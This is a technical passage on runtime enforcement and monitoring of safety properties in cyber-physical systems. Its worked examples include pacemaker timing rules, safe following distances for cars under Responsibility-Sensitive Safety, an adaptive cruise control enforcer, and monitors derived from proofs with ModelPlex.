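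All these designs use "stop" as the default command. Lee and colleagues consider stopping safe for a PCA pump, at least for a reasonable time, because the patient may suffer more pain but is not in danger of an overdose. They contrast this with an insulin pump, where stopping lets blood glucose rise, which is also harmful.

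## Pacing deadlines in a pacemaker

Unlike a painkiller pump, a pacemaker may not be safe to stop even briefly. This implanted device senses the heart's electrical activity and sends a small electrical pulse when a beat is overdue. If a patient's heart cannot keep its own rhythm, the dangerous fault is a missing pulse. A checker on the pacemaker's output therefore cannot use "stop" as its default command.

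Roop (2021), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, lists five timing rules for a pacemaker connected to an atrium (an upper chamber of the heart) and a ventricle (a lower chamber). In these rules, a beat is either natural, meaning the pacemaker sensed it, or paced, meaning the pacemaker sent a pulse.

| Rule | Kind | Event that completes a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No atrial and ventricular pulses at the same time | prohibition | a pulse |
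| 2. A ventricular beat follows each atrial beat within a set time | deadline | a clock tick |
| 3. An atrial beat follows each ventricular beat within a set time | deadline | a clock tick |
| 4. No second ventricular beat until a set time after the last | prohibition | a ventricular beat |
| 5. Another ventricular beat within a set time of the last | deadline | a clock tick |

Suppose rule 5 allows 1,000 ms without a beat (60 beats a minute) and the clock ticks once a millisecond. Rule 5 is a safety property, like the valve's 60-second deadline, because the 1,001st tick without a beat completes a bad prefix. The other four rules are safety properties too.

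An enforcer that can only block commands still cannot guarantee rule 5 because, as Schneider pointed out, nothing can stop time. After 1,000 silent ticks, it could only withhold the pulse the patient needs. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turned Schneider's remark into an exact condition.

### Events that an enforcer can and cannot prevent

Basin and colleagues divide events into controllable ones, which an enforcer can prevent, and only-observable ones, which it can detect but not prevent. For a checker on the pacemaker's output, pulses are controllable, while clock ticks and natural beats are only-observable. The division depends on where the checker is placed as well as on the event. In a computer system, for example, most components can detect that an administrator has given a user new permissions but cannot prevent it.

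As in Schneider's model, the enforcer checks each event before it happens, and halts the system or refuses the event if it would break the policy. But if the enforcer can only observe an event, it detects the violation and cannot prevent it.

The enforcer must also be sound, meaning that it prevents every execution that violates the policy, and transparent, meaning that it never interferes with one that complies. Without the transparency requirement, an enforcer could meet any deadline for answering requests by refusing them all.

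The trace universe, U, is the set of traces that can occur. For policies about time, Basin and colleagues let U contain every infinite trace with infinitely many ticks, and all the finite beginnings of those traces. This excludes traces in which infinitely many commands fit between two ticks. The choice of universe can change a property's classification. "There is always another tick to come" is a liveness property if all infinite traces are possible. If every infinite trace in U has infinitely many ticks, the property always holds, so it is trivially a safety property.

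### Two policies with the same time limit

Two policies from the same paper look alike but differ in whether a blocking enforcer can guarantee them:

- After a failure, no login may occur for at least 3 time units.
- After a request, a delivery must occur within 3 time units.

Logins, requests and deliveries are controllable, while failures and ticks are only observable. An event can fall anywhere between two ticks, so the third tick after it may come little more than two time units later. The formal versions therefore use the fourth tick as the boundary.

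For the login policy, the enforcer counts the ticks since the last failure. If the record is "failure, tick, tick" and a login comes next, the enforcer blocks it. After the fourth tick, it allows logins again. Every violation ends in a login, so the enforcer can always prevent the violation by blocking that login.

The record "request, tick, tick, tick" complies with the delivery policy because a delivery could still come before the next tick, so a transparent enforcer must let the whole record pass. If a fourth tick comes next, the policy is broken, and the enforcer could not have intervened earlier without violating transparency. Therefore, no blocking enforcer can guarantee this policy.

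Both policies are safety properties in Alpern and Schneider's sense. To separate them, Basin and colleagues generalise the definition. Let O be the set of only-observable events, and let σ_i again be the first i events of σ. A property P is a safety property relative to U and O if

`∀σ ∈ U: σ ∉ P ⇒ (∃i ≥ 0: σ_i does not end in an event from O, and ∀τ: σ_i τ ∉ P ∩ U)`

This adds two conditions to the original formula: continuations count only if they can occur in U, and each violating trace must have a bad prefix that does not end in an only-observable event. A trace up to a login that breaks the first policy is such a prefix.

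The delivery policy fails the definition because U contains finite traces, including the one that ends with the fourth tick. The only bad prefix of that trace is the whole trace, which ends in a tick. If a login followed the fourth tick, the trace up to that login would be a bad prefix ending in a controllable event.

### The theorem and its price

Assume that a program can decide which finite records belong to U. Basin and colleagues prove that a blocking enforcer for P exists exactly when three conditions hold:

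1. P is a safety property relative to U and O.
2. A program can decide, for any finite record, whether some trace in both P and U begins with it.
3. The empty record satisfies P.

The second condition excludes safety properties that no program can check, such as Roşu's example with an uncomputable set of tick counts. The third means that the system has not broken the policy before it starts. Together these conditions are necessary and sufficient, whereas Schneider's were only necessary.

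The proof that the conditions are sufficient describes the enforcer. It lets an event through if the record with that event added is still the beginning of an allowed trace. The second condition ensures that the enforcer can decide this. The first ensures that adding an only-observable event never turns such a record into a bad prefix, so the enforcer never needs to stop an only-observable event.

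Rule 5 fails the first condition because its violations end in ticks. Whether a checker can enforce Rule 4, the minimum gap, depends on the rule's wording. If it restricts only pulses, a blocking enforcer can guarantee it. In Roop's worked trace, which has a minimum gap of three ticks, an enforcer passes only two of the pacemaker's four pulses. If the rule also covers natural beats, a violation can end in an early natural beat, which no checker can block.

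Whether an enforcer can guarantee a policy about undoing work also depends on the classification. Suppose that after any failure the system must undo all its previous actions, in reverse order, before doing anything else. An enforcer can guarantee this policy if it can prevent failures. Otherwise, a second failure during the undoing would violate the policy, and the enforcer could observe the violation but not prevent it.

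Basin and colleagues also determined how hard it is to tell whether a blocking enforcer exists:

| How the policy is written | Difficulty of deciding whether it is enforceable |
|---|---|
| Finite-state automaton | PSPACE-complete |
| Linear temporal logic, without time limits | PSPACE-complete |
| Temporal logic with time limits | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Pushdown automaton, which has an unlimited stack | undecidable |

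EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Time limits increase the memory needed because a large limit takes only a few digits to write in a formula. The number 1,000 takes ten binary digits, but the translation that Basin and colleagues use replaces it with about a thousand separate steps.

These are worst-case results for arbitrary policies. Rule 5 is easy to check because a deterministic automaton for it needs little more than a counter from 0 to 1,000. An engineer only has to see that a tick leads from the state "1,000 ms of silence" to a violation.

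### Inserting the missing pulse

If the enforcer can insert commands, it can guarantee the deadline. It counts ticks since the last beat and, if 1,000 pass without another, sends a pulse before the next tick. The enforcer still cannot control the clock, but after the pulse, the next tick no longer violates the deadline.

The enforcer should also wait as long as the rule allows. Sending a pulse after 900 ms would meet the deadline, but it would sometimes pace a heart that was about to beat naturally at 950 ms, which would violate transparency. But waiting until the last tick leaves no margin for a slow circuit. If a pulse takes δ ms to leave the device, the enforcer must order it after at most 1,000 − δ ms, which requires measuring δ.

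The guarantee covers the pacemaker's pulses but not the heartbeats they are meant to trigger. If a lead, the wire that carries the pulse to the heart, has broken, the enforcer records a paced beat that never happened. To confirm that each pulse caused a beat, the pacemaker would also have to sense the heart's response.

Basin and colleagues object that edit automata, an earlier model of enforcers that can insert events, leave it unclear how the enforcer and the system are supposed to interact. *Runtime Enforcement of Reactive Systems using Synchronous Enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2017) specifies that interaction step by step for devices that run in fixed cycles.

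### An enforcer that edits every cycle

A synchronous program, such as pacemaker software, repeats a cycle of reading inputs, computing outputs and sending them. An enforcer cannot halt such a program or hold back its outputs without disrupting the device, so Pinisetty and colleagues let it edit inputs and outputs within the cycle. The enforcer reads the signals from the heart, changes them if necessary, and passes them to the pacemaker program. It then reads the program's outputs, changes them if necessary, and sends them to the heart.

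Let E(σ) be the record that the enforcer releases when it receives σ. The definition imposes five constraints:

- **Soundness:** E(σ) always satisfies the property.
- **Monotonicity:** the enforcer cannot take back anything it has released.
- **Instantaneity:** E(σ) has exactly as many events as σ, so every cycle gets an immediate reply.
- **Transparency:** if adding the new event unchanged to E(σ) would satisfy the property, the enforcer does not change it.
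- **Causality:** the enforcer settles the inputs first, before the program has replied to them, and only then edits the outputs.

The enforcer can supply a missing pulse even though instantaneity forbids it from inserting an extra event. An event here is a whole cycle's set of signals, each either present or absent. When the enforcer changes "no pulse" to "pulse" in the cycle at 1,000 ms, the heart receives a command that the program never issued, but the number of events stays the same.

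The transparency test uses the record the enforcer has released, not the one it received. After correcting one bad cycle, the enforcer must therefore pass the next acceptable event unchanged. In a pacemaker, the program regains control in the cycle after an inserted pulse. An earlier kind of enforcer, called a shield, could instead ignore the program's outputs after two errors in quick succession, according to Pinisetty and colleagues.

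A synchronous enforcer exists only if it can never get stuck. Write the property as an automaton whose states summarise the record, with one state q_v for "violated". Every state must be reachable, and no transition leads out of q_v. Let x be the inputs in a cycle and y the outputs. Pinisetty and colleagues prove that an enforcer exists exactly when

`∀q ≠ q_v: ∃(x, y) such that (x, y) leads from q to some q′ ≠ q_v`

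Every allowed state must have an allowed next step. A safety property can fail this test, because the automaton may contain an allowed state from which every step leads to a violation.

### A deadline against a refractory period

Two reasonable pacemaker rules can create such a state. After a beat, heart muscle cannot respond to another pulse for a short time, called the refractory period. Suppose one rule forbids a second ventricular beat, natural or paced, for 300 ms after the last one, and another requires a ventricular beat within 150 ms after every atrial beat. These are versions of rules 4 and 2, with invented numbers.

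| Time | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | ventricular beat | no other ventricular beat may occur before 300 ms |
| 100 ms | atrial beat | a ventricular beat must occur by 250 ms |
| 250 ms | any | a ventricular beat breaks the refractory rule, and its absence breaks the deadline |

Just before 250 ms, no rule has been broken, but the next step will break one whatever the signals are. The combined property therefore fails the test, although an enforcer could guarantee each rule separately.

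Pinisetty and colleagues repair such properties by deleting states. They merge a state with q_v if every step from it leads to q_v, and repeat this until no such state remains. For these two rules, they delete states backwards from 250 ms to the atrial beat at 100 ms. The deletions stop there because the state just before that beat still allows a step without an atrial beat. The repaired property forbids atrial beats in the first 150 ms after a ventricular beat. An atrial beat at 150 ms or later causes no conflict, because its deadline falls at 300 ms or later.

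This procedure finds the part of the property from which the enforcer can always continue, and it excludes no more behaviour than necessary. That part is like Roşu's largest persistent subset for the infusion pump. Sometimes nothing useful is left, as in one of the paper's examples, where every possible second event is a violation and so no repair exists.

The enforcer cannot stop an atrium from beating early. It satisfies the repaired property by deleting the early beat's signal before the pacemaker program reads it, so the 150 ms deadline never starts. Ordinary pacemakers do something similar. Roop's timing diagram includes a "post-ventricular atrial refractory period", during which an atrial signal does not start the usual wait for a ventricular beat.

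Editing a sensor signal can also make the test too easy to pass. Suppose rule 5 still sets a deadline of 1,000 ms, but somebody mistakenly programs a minimum gap of 1,200 ms, which restricts pulses but not natural beats. If the heart is silent at 1,000 ms, sending a pulse would break the minimum gap, and withholding one would break the deadline. The test is still satisfied, because a natural beat would be an allowed next step. Pinisetty and colleagues' algorithm would therefore change the input from "no beat" to "beat". The released record would satisfy both rules even though the patient's heart had not beaten.

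For a rule about the heart itself, the test should require an allowed output for every input that the heart can produce:

`∀q ≠ q_v: ∀x: ∃y such that (x, y) leads from q to some q′ ≠ q_v`

The mistaken settings fail this stricter test because no output is acceptable after 1,000 ms of silence. The 300 ms and 150 ms rules also fail it, even after the repair, unless someone rules out early atrial beats or rewrites the deadline to ignore them. Someone also has to decide, based on the patient's heart, which rule takes priority when two conflict.

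In their work on enforcement, Basin and colleagues cite a related definition of safety by Rüdiger Ehlers and Bernd Finkbeiner that distinguishes a system's inputs from its outputs. The corresponding decision problems are harder. They are EXPTIME-complete for automata and 2EXPTIME-complete for linear temporal logic, so they take exponential and doubly exponential time, respectively.

### What the enforcers cost

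Pinisetty and colleagues timed a software version of their enforcer on an embedded computer with a 1 GHz ARM processor. They ran each test program five times for 1,000 cycles, with and without the enforcer. The pacemaker program took 7.3 microseconds per cycle alone and 8.3 with the enforcer, an increase of 14%. When they connected the program to a simulated heart with a faulty rhythm, the enforcer raised the time from 9.2 to 10.3 microseconds, or 12%. Smaller programs had overheads of up to 39%, because the fixed time needed to call the enforcer was a larger share of the total.

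These figures cover only the simplest kind of rule. The pacemaker enforcer kept atrial and ventricular signals from occurring together, in both the program's inputs and its outputs. It had no deadlines to enforce, so the experiment did not test inserting an overdue pulse.

*Security of Pacemakers using Run-Time Verification*, a 2018 paper that Roop's slides draw on, proposed a wearable monitor that reads the heart's electrical signals through the skin and sounds an alarm if the timing is wrong. In one example, ventricular beats must be at least 900 ms apart, but two come at 208 and 451 ms. The monitor reports a violation at the second beat, 243 ms after the first, too late to prevent it. *Securing implantable medical devices with runtime enforcement hardware* (2019) therefore proposed an enforcer instead, a circuit built for each patient that guarantees a minimum level of pacing.

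Roop's slides report measurements for enforcers of this kind, which engineers generated from the five rules to run on a small programmable logic chip. The chip's basic building blocks are called logic elements.

| Rules | States | Logic elements | Minimum added delay | Power at 100 kHz | Time to verify the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 2 | 8 | 8.2 ns | 0.03 mW | under 0.01 s |
| Rule 5 | 3 | 158 | 120 ns | 0.05 mW | under 0.01 s |
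| All five, in one compact automaton | 5 | 343 | 206 ns | 0.07 mW | 0.08 s |
| All five, joined by "and" | 17 | 761 | not given | not given | 12.6 s |

The minimum delays apply at the chip's top speed. At 100 kHz, the speed assumed for the power estimates, a signal takes 20 microseconds to pass through, which is 0.002% of a 1,000 ms deadline.

Power is a more serious concern than delay. A typical pacemaker battery, with 1 amp-hour at 2.8 volts, can supply an average of only about 0.03 mW for ten years. The compact enforcer alone would drain it in less than five years at 0.07 mW. But that figure is for a general-purpose programmable chip, and a purpose-built chip should need much less.

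A model checker verified that no input could ever take the circuit into a violating state. This verification matters because the enforcer can change any signal in either direction, so a fault in it could be catastrophic. Roop argues that the failure rate of the whole system equals the enforcer's, since the enforcer takes over when the pacemaker program fails. That is true only for failures that break one of the five rules, so a program that paces at a steady but unsuitable rate within the limits would not trigger the enforcer. The program and the enforcer also depend on the same leads, so a broken lead would stop both from working.

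### How long a verdict can take

Another advantage of a deadline over "eventually" is that it limits how long a monitor can remain undecided. In metric temporal logic, operators carry time intervals, so `◇[1,1000] beat` means that a beat occurs between 1 and 1,000 ms from now. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (2026) defines a formula's horizon as the smallest number of time steps within which a monitor can reach the verdict. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) notes that a formula has a finite horizon if all its intervals are bounded.

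An engineer can calculate an upper limit from the formula. A statement about the present moment has horizon 0. "Not" leaves the horizon unchanged, and "and" and "or" take the larger of the two horizons. A temporal operator adds the end of its interval:

`h(◇[a,b] φ) = h(□[a,b] φ) = b + h(φ)`

The formula `◇[1,1000] beat` has a horizon of 1,000 ms. If a beat comes at 800 ms, the monitor reports "satisfied" then, and if none comes, it reports "violated" at 1,000 ms. The property "a beat comes within 1,000 ms, and another follows within 1,000 ms of it" has a horizon of 2,000 ms. A property with a finite horizon is both a safety and a guarantee property, so a monitor reaches a verdict on every trace.

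The full pacemaker rule requires every beat to be followed by another within 1,000 ms. Because the rule applies indefinitely, a monitor can never confirm that it will always hold. But the monitor can determine within 1,000 ms of each beat whether the rule has been violated, so it detects every violation. It can never reach a verdict on the unbounded rule "every beat is eventually followed by another".

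Stating the rule in terms of the past does not make detection earlier. The monitor can immediately check at each tick that "at every moment after the first beat, there has been a beat in the last 1,000 ms." *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) defines the horizon of a past-time formula as how far back the monitor must look, so the horizon limits memory instead of delay. The alarm still sounds about 1,000 ms after the last beat, because the monitor has no earlier evidence of a violation.

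An enforcer can use the same interval as the last moment at which to act. Su, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Enforcement of CPS against Signal Temporal Logic*, build enforcers for rules about continuously varying signals. One of their examples is a car that must come to a stop between 5 and 10 seconds from the start, and must not exceed a speed of 30 until it does. The enforcer works in stages:

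1. Before 5 seconds, it only lowers speeds above 30.
2. From 5 seconds, it also watches for a stop. If the car stops, the rule is satisfied and the enforcer makes no further changes.
3. At 10 seconds, if the car has not stopped, the enforcer changes the speed to 0.

The enforcer normally wakes only when a condition such as "speed is at most 30" becomes true or false. A deadline can arrive without any change in the signal, so Su and colleagues add wake-up events at the ends of each interval. They also suggest scheduling these events slightly early so that the enforcer can act before a violation. A pacemaker's enforcer likewise needs a wake-up event a little before 1,000 ms.

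The Python prototype took between 0.08 and 0.34 milliseconds to process test signals with 2 to 20 violations, but it only handles formulas without nested temporal operators. It could enforce one pacing deadline, but not "after every beat, another within 1,000 ms", which puts a deadline inside "always". The method also treats the signal as a number that the enforcer can overwrite. That is realistic for a pulse, which the device can send at once, but not for the speed of a moving car, which cannot drop to 0 instantly.

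If ticks are far apart, the enforcer may also need to act between them. With a tick every 300 ms, a 1,000 ms deadline falls between the ticks at 900 and 1,200 ms. An enforcer that can act only on ticks would have to pace at 900 ms and might pre-empt a natural beat. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. In its cruise-control example, the controller issues commands once a second, but the enforcer calculates when a limit will be reached and inserts its own command at 5.22 seconds.

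Enforcers that cause actions can also handle the kind of policy that Basin and colleagues began with. Su and colleagues cite *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (2024), by François Hublet, David Basin, Srđan Krstić and two others. The paper uses a logic that combines time limits with data, so a policy can require a delivery to the particular customer who made a request. Its enforcer is proactive, meaning that it can cause an action when a deadline approaches, without waiting for the system to attempt one. It can therefore guarantee delivery within 3 time units, provided that it has the goods to deliver.

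## Safe distance between two cars

A pacemaker's enforcer can send a missing pulse almost immediately, but no enforcer can stop a moving car immediately. A car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and braking at 6 m/s² needs about 4 seconds and 52 metres to stop.

"Never hit the car ahead" is a safety property, because contact completes a bad prefix. But in the last moments before contact, no command can prevent it. A checker can block a command to accelerate, but it cannot block the car's momentum. Contact is therefore an only-observable event, like a clock tick, which the checker can observe but not block. By Basin and colleagues' theorem, an enforcer that only blocks commands cannot guarantee the property. The theorem is about sequences of events in general and does not model physics, so this is an application of it. An enforcer that can also insert commands does better only if it brakes early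 enough.

### The recoverable set

The recoverable set contains the states from which some available sequence of commands keeps the property true, whatever the modelled environment does. For two cars in one lane, a state consists of the gap between them and their speeds. The commands make the rear car accelerate, hold its speed or brake, and the environment is the front car.

Outside the recoverable set, the front car can act in a way that causes a collision whatever the rear car does. The collision may never happen, because the driver in front may not brake. But a checker that must guarantee safety cannot rely on this, so it must keep the state inside the recoverable set, which is a stricter property than avoiding collisions. At each check, it computes the states that the proposed command could lead to before the next check. If any of them could be outside the set, it replaces the command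 with braking.

A command to accelerate can take the car out of the set, but the checker can refuse it. The car can also leave the set without a new command, if it holds its speed while the gap shrinks. The checker must therefore be able to insert a brake command as well as refuse other commands. Braking is the default command from here on, although a car stopped in a traffic lane is also a hazard.

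The infusion pump posed a similar problem because its checker had to order a stop before the dose reached the limit, but the only physical quantity that checker needed was the motor's stopping time. For the car, the boundary of the recoverable set also depends on what another driver might do.

### Three models of the car ahead

Suppose the front car travels at v_f and the rear car at a higher speed v. The rear car can brake at rate b and has distance s to spare beyond the minimum gap. We ignore reaction time for now. The rear car's highest safe speed depends on what the front car does next.

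If the front car holds its speed, the rear car only has to lose the difference between the two speeds. While it does so, it closes the gap by (v − v_f)²/2b, and the cars are closest when their speeds match. This distance must not exceed s, so

`v ≤ v_f + √(2bs)`

If the front car brakes equally hard, both cars come to a stop. The rear car travels v²/2b and the front car v_f²/2b, and the difference must not exceed s:

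`v ≤ √(v_f² + 2bs)`

If the front car stops dead, for example because it hits a wall, the rear car must stop within s:

`v ≤ √(2bs)`

The table gives the limits for a front car at 13.89 m/s (50 km/h), 40 m to spare and braking of 6 m/s².

| What the front car does | Speed limit for the rear car | Time the rear car must brake from that speed |
|---|---|---|
| Holds its speed | 35.8 m/s (129 km/h) | 3.7 s, until the speeds match |
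| Brakes equally hard | 25.9 m/s (93 km/h) | 4.3 s, until it stops |
| Stops dead | 21.9 m/s (79 km/h) | 3.7 s, until it stops |

A command to continue at 30 m/s passes only if the checker assumes that the front car will hold its speed. A command to continue at 24 m/s fails only if the checker assumes that the front car might stop instantly. The rear car would then need 48 m to stop, so it would still be moving at almost 10 m/s after the 40 m available. The commands and sensor readings are identical in all these cases, so the checker cannot use them to determine which limit to apply. Keeping an aircraft clear of the ground is easier in this respect because the terrain is stationary and already mapped.

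The braking time is the lookahead, which is how far ahead the checker must reason before it can release a command. Although "never" has no time limit, about 4 seconds is enough here, because once the rear car has stopped, or has matched the speed of a front car that never slows down, it can stay safe indefinitely. The lookahead is longer on a slippery road. If both cars can brake at only 1 m/s², the limit for equal braking falls to 16.5 m/s, and the checker must look 16.5 seconds ahead.

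### Adding the reaction time

A real car takes some time to start braking after braking becomes necessary. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) include this delay in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules presented in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They work at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

They wanted formal rules because they did not think road testing could establish the level of safety they were aiming for. They put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers in the United States at about one per million hours of driving, and they wanted self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that by driving alone would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count.

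Let ρ be the response time, a the hardest acceleration the rear car may apply during that time, b_r the braking it is sure to achieve afterwards, and b_f the hardest braking it expects from the front car. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates for the whole response time while the front car is already braking as hard as it can. The minimum safe gap is then

`d_min = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)`

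or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers during the response time. The other two are the rear car's braking distance from its new, higher speed and the front car's braking distance. With no response time and equal brakes, this is the equal-braking condition from the table. As b_f grows without limit, it becomes the condition for a front car that stops dead.

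For a checker, ρ must include the time until its next check as well as any delay in the brakes. If the car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time and the other numbers are those in the table, a response time of half a second lowers the speed limit from 25.9 to 22.2 m/s, and a full second lowers it to 18.9 m/s.

RSS also specifies what the rear car must do when the gap falls below d_min. For the first ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that it must brake at b_r or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and it must not set off again while the gap is unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car obeying this rule never hits the car ahead. A collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe. The definition of d_min ensures that the required response ends without contact, either with a safe gap or at a standstill.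 The same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) restates two rules as theorems about models that combine a controller with equations of motion. The first is the rule for cars travelling in the same direction, and the second is a companion rule for cars travelling towards each other.

### Objections to the safe-distance rule

The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_f, and the rear car has no way of knowing how hard that car can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede this. A higher b_f covers more of what might happen but forces cars to keep further apart. For two cars that both travel at 30 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and rear braking of 6 m/s², the formula gives:

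| Hardest braking expected from the front car | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 20 m |
| 8 m/s² | 39 m |
| 10 m/s² | 50 m |
| No limit | 95 m |

Without a limit on how hard the car ahead is assumed to brake, every driver must treat it as if it were standing still, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally. They argue that regulators should choose the numbers used to calculate the safe distance, because those numbers establish what each driver may assume about the others. Their choice determines who is responsible for an accident, but a front car that hits a fallen tree will still decelerate faster than any reasonable limit.

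The formula's proof also assumes that b_r is smaller than b_f, so that the cars are closest either at the start or after both have stopped. But the same paper suggests a larger b_r for robotic cars, because they brake more effectively than human drivers. If b_r exceeds b_f, the cars may be closest while both are still moving. Suppose the rear car travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², the front car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², and there is no response time. The formula gives a safe gap of 6.25 m, but the cars need 12.5 m. If they start 10 m apart, they collide after 1.4 seconds. The definition of a safe distance still applies when b_r exceeds b_f, but an engineer has to calculate the distance differently.

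A more basic objection is that RSS replaces "never be in a collision" with "never cause one". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that the stronger requirement is impossible to meet in traffic. Their example is a car in the middle lane of a motorway with other cars on all sides. If those cars may do anything, no action by the middle car rules out a collision, so its state is outside the recoverable set. The car could meet the stronger requirement only by staying out of traffic. They therefore assume that other drivers behave reasonably, an assumption they base on the legal duty of care. There would be no collisions if every road user kept to the rules and the assumptions, but no single checker can ensure that they all do.

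The rule for cars approaching head-on depends even more on the other driver. Suppose each car is travelling at 13.89 m/s and accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during a response time of 1 second. The car on the correct side of the road then brakes at 3 m/s², and the other, which RSS expects to brake harder, brakes at 6 m/s². They need a gap of about 93 m. A checker in one car can make that car brake, but if the other keeps coming, they will still collide.

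RSS also deliberately gives no protection against a driver who approaches too fast from behind. Each nearby car sets an upper limit on how hard the checker's own car may accelerate, and the checker can satisfy them all by obeying the lowest. If a rule also required the car to speed up when somebody approached from behind, it could conflict with the requirement to brake for the car in front. The checker would then deadlock in the same way as the pacemaker with incompatible timing rules, and it would have to consider all the nearby cars together.

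### An enforcer for adaptive cruise control

In June 2026, Sarwar and colleagues applied their enforcer to adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. The gap must stay above 10 m. A faulty controller issues one command a second.

The requirement is a hybrid automaton, a state machine whose states also contain equations of motion. Its states are driving modes such as accelerating, cruising and decelerating. Each mode has conditions for staying in it and for switching to another. After each reading of the gap and speed, the enforcer calculates whether the car will break the conditions of its current mode in the next second. If so, the enforcer acts before that happens.

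In the example, the rear car starts 95 m behind the front car at 10 m/s, and the front car drives at a constant 13.89 m/s. Without the enforcer, the gap eventually falls below 10 m. The enforcer intervenes four times when it is running.

| Time | Gap | Speed | Controller's command | What the enforcer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 s | 98.9 m | 10.0 m/s | accelerate | delays the command until 1.29 s, when the gap passes 100 m |
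| 5.22 s | 100.0 m | 19.4 m/s | none | inserts "cruise" |
| 9.00 s | 79.2 m | 19.4 m/s | accelerate | suppresses the command |
| 10.67 s | 70.0 m | 19.4 m/s | none | inserts "decelerate" |

At 15 seconds, the gap is 55.6 m and the rear car has slowed to 15.0 m/s. The paper's trace lists a gap of 9.15 m at 7 seconds, which would violate the requirement, but the neighbouring entries imply this is a misprint for 90.15 m.

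None of these interventions was urgent. At 1 second, the rear car was slower than the front car, so the gap was growing. At 10.67 seconds, the gap was 60 m more than the required 10 m. If the front car holds its speed, as the example assumes, and the rear car can brake at 6 m/s², the rear car's highest safe speed at that gap is 40.7 m/s, more than twice its actual speed. The enforcer intervened because the gap had reached one of the automaton's thresholds, 100 m or 70 m. The enforcer is transparent with respect to the automaton, but the automaton is much stricter than the 10 m requirement.

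Sarwar and colleagues derive the thresholds from a curve of safe speeds, for which they print the formula

`V_safe = √(V_f² + 2·K·(d − S_d))`

where d is the gap, S_d is the 10 m minimum, and K is the braking limit, given as −6 m/s². With 40 m to spare, the number under the root is 193 − 480, so the formula has no real solution. With K = +6 it gives 25.9 m/s, which is the limit if the front car brakes equally hard. But their text states that the front car holds its speed, and the limit is then 35.8 m/s.

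The formula may come from a different calculation, since it also gives the speed from which a car can slow to V_f within a fixed stretch of road. That calculation ignores the distance the front car covers in the meantime, but with the sign corrected, the omission errs on the safe side. A more important discrepancy is that the paper's example limits deceleration to 3 m/s², not 6. With brakes that weak, the corrected formula's 25.9 m/s would be too fast behind a front car that brakes equally hard, and the limit would be 20.8 m/s.

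The paper's formal test of whether an enforcer exists is also too weak. Like the test for the pacemaker's enforcer, it requires every allowed state to have an allowed next step. But the paper gives every mode a "stutter" transition that changes nothing, so every automaton passes. A car that is 11 m behind and closing at 20 m/s passes the test, although no command can keep the gap above 10 m. The guarantee holds only if the thresholds keep the car inside the recoverable set, which must be shown separately.

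The enforcer took an average of 4.67 milliseconds to respond to each event, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 14 cm. This delay is minor compared with the 1-second interval between samples. The experiment simulated only one scenario, in which the front car never braked.

### Monitors derived from a proof

Every speed limit above is a theorem about a model, so it is useful only while the real cars behave like the model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) makes the same point about safety proofs for physical machines in general. A checker can test whether a machine behaves like its model by using ModelPlex, a method Mitsch and Platzer (2016) present in *ModelPlex*. The method takes a model already proved safe and derives monitors that compare the real machine with it.

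A monitor that simply tested the safety requirement would report a collision after it had happened. ModelPlex therefore produces three kinds of monitor that look for earlier signs of trouble:

- A controller monitor tests whether the model's controller could have issued the proposed command. If not, the checker replaces the command before it reaches the actuator.
- A model monitor compares the latest sensor readings with the previous ones and tests whether the model can explain the change.
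- A prediction monitor tests whether the machine would stay safe until the next check even if its motion differed from the model by a stated amount.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example in which a robot drives down a corridor towards an obstacle at distance d. The robot's top speed is V, and at most ε seconds pass between decisions. It drives slowly enough that the model can treat stopping as instantaneous. The controller may stop the robot at any time. It may also choose any speed up to V, but only if d ≥ εV, because the robot can then travel no further than d before the next decision. The proof shows that d never becomes negative, however many times this cycle repeats.

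To derive a monitor, ModelPlex starts with a logical formula which states that some run of the model leads from the old measurements to the new ones. A theorem prover simplifies this formula in advance. It removes everything that it can prove once and for all, until only arithmetic on the measured values remains. For the robot, the main part of the controller monitor is

`(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0`

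where v⁺ is the proposed speed. The program that proposes it can be as complicated as its designers like, and nobody has to verify it.

The monitor for the robot's surroundings, which Bohrer's team call the plant monitor, tests the time t⁺ since the last decision and the new distance d⁺:

`0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε and d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)`

This test is looser than the exact prediction `d⁺ = d − v·t⁺`, which real sensors would rarely match. It requires only that the robot still have room to continue at its present speed for the rest of the interval. If an obstacle's distance jumps from 75 cm to 50 cm between readings, the change contradicts the model but passes the test, because 50 cm is still enough room. The monitor therefore raises an alarm only when the difference between model and reality affects safety.

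Monitors for realistic models are longer but still practical. Mitsch and Platzer derived a controller monitor from an existing model of adaptive cruise control, whose safety proof had 969 steps. The monitor contained 78 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators, and their faster method generated it in 3.3 seconds. Evaluating such a formula takes time proportional to its length. Deciding whether it holds for all values can take doubly exponential time, so ModelPlex does this in advance.

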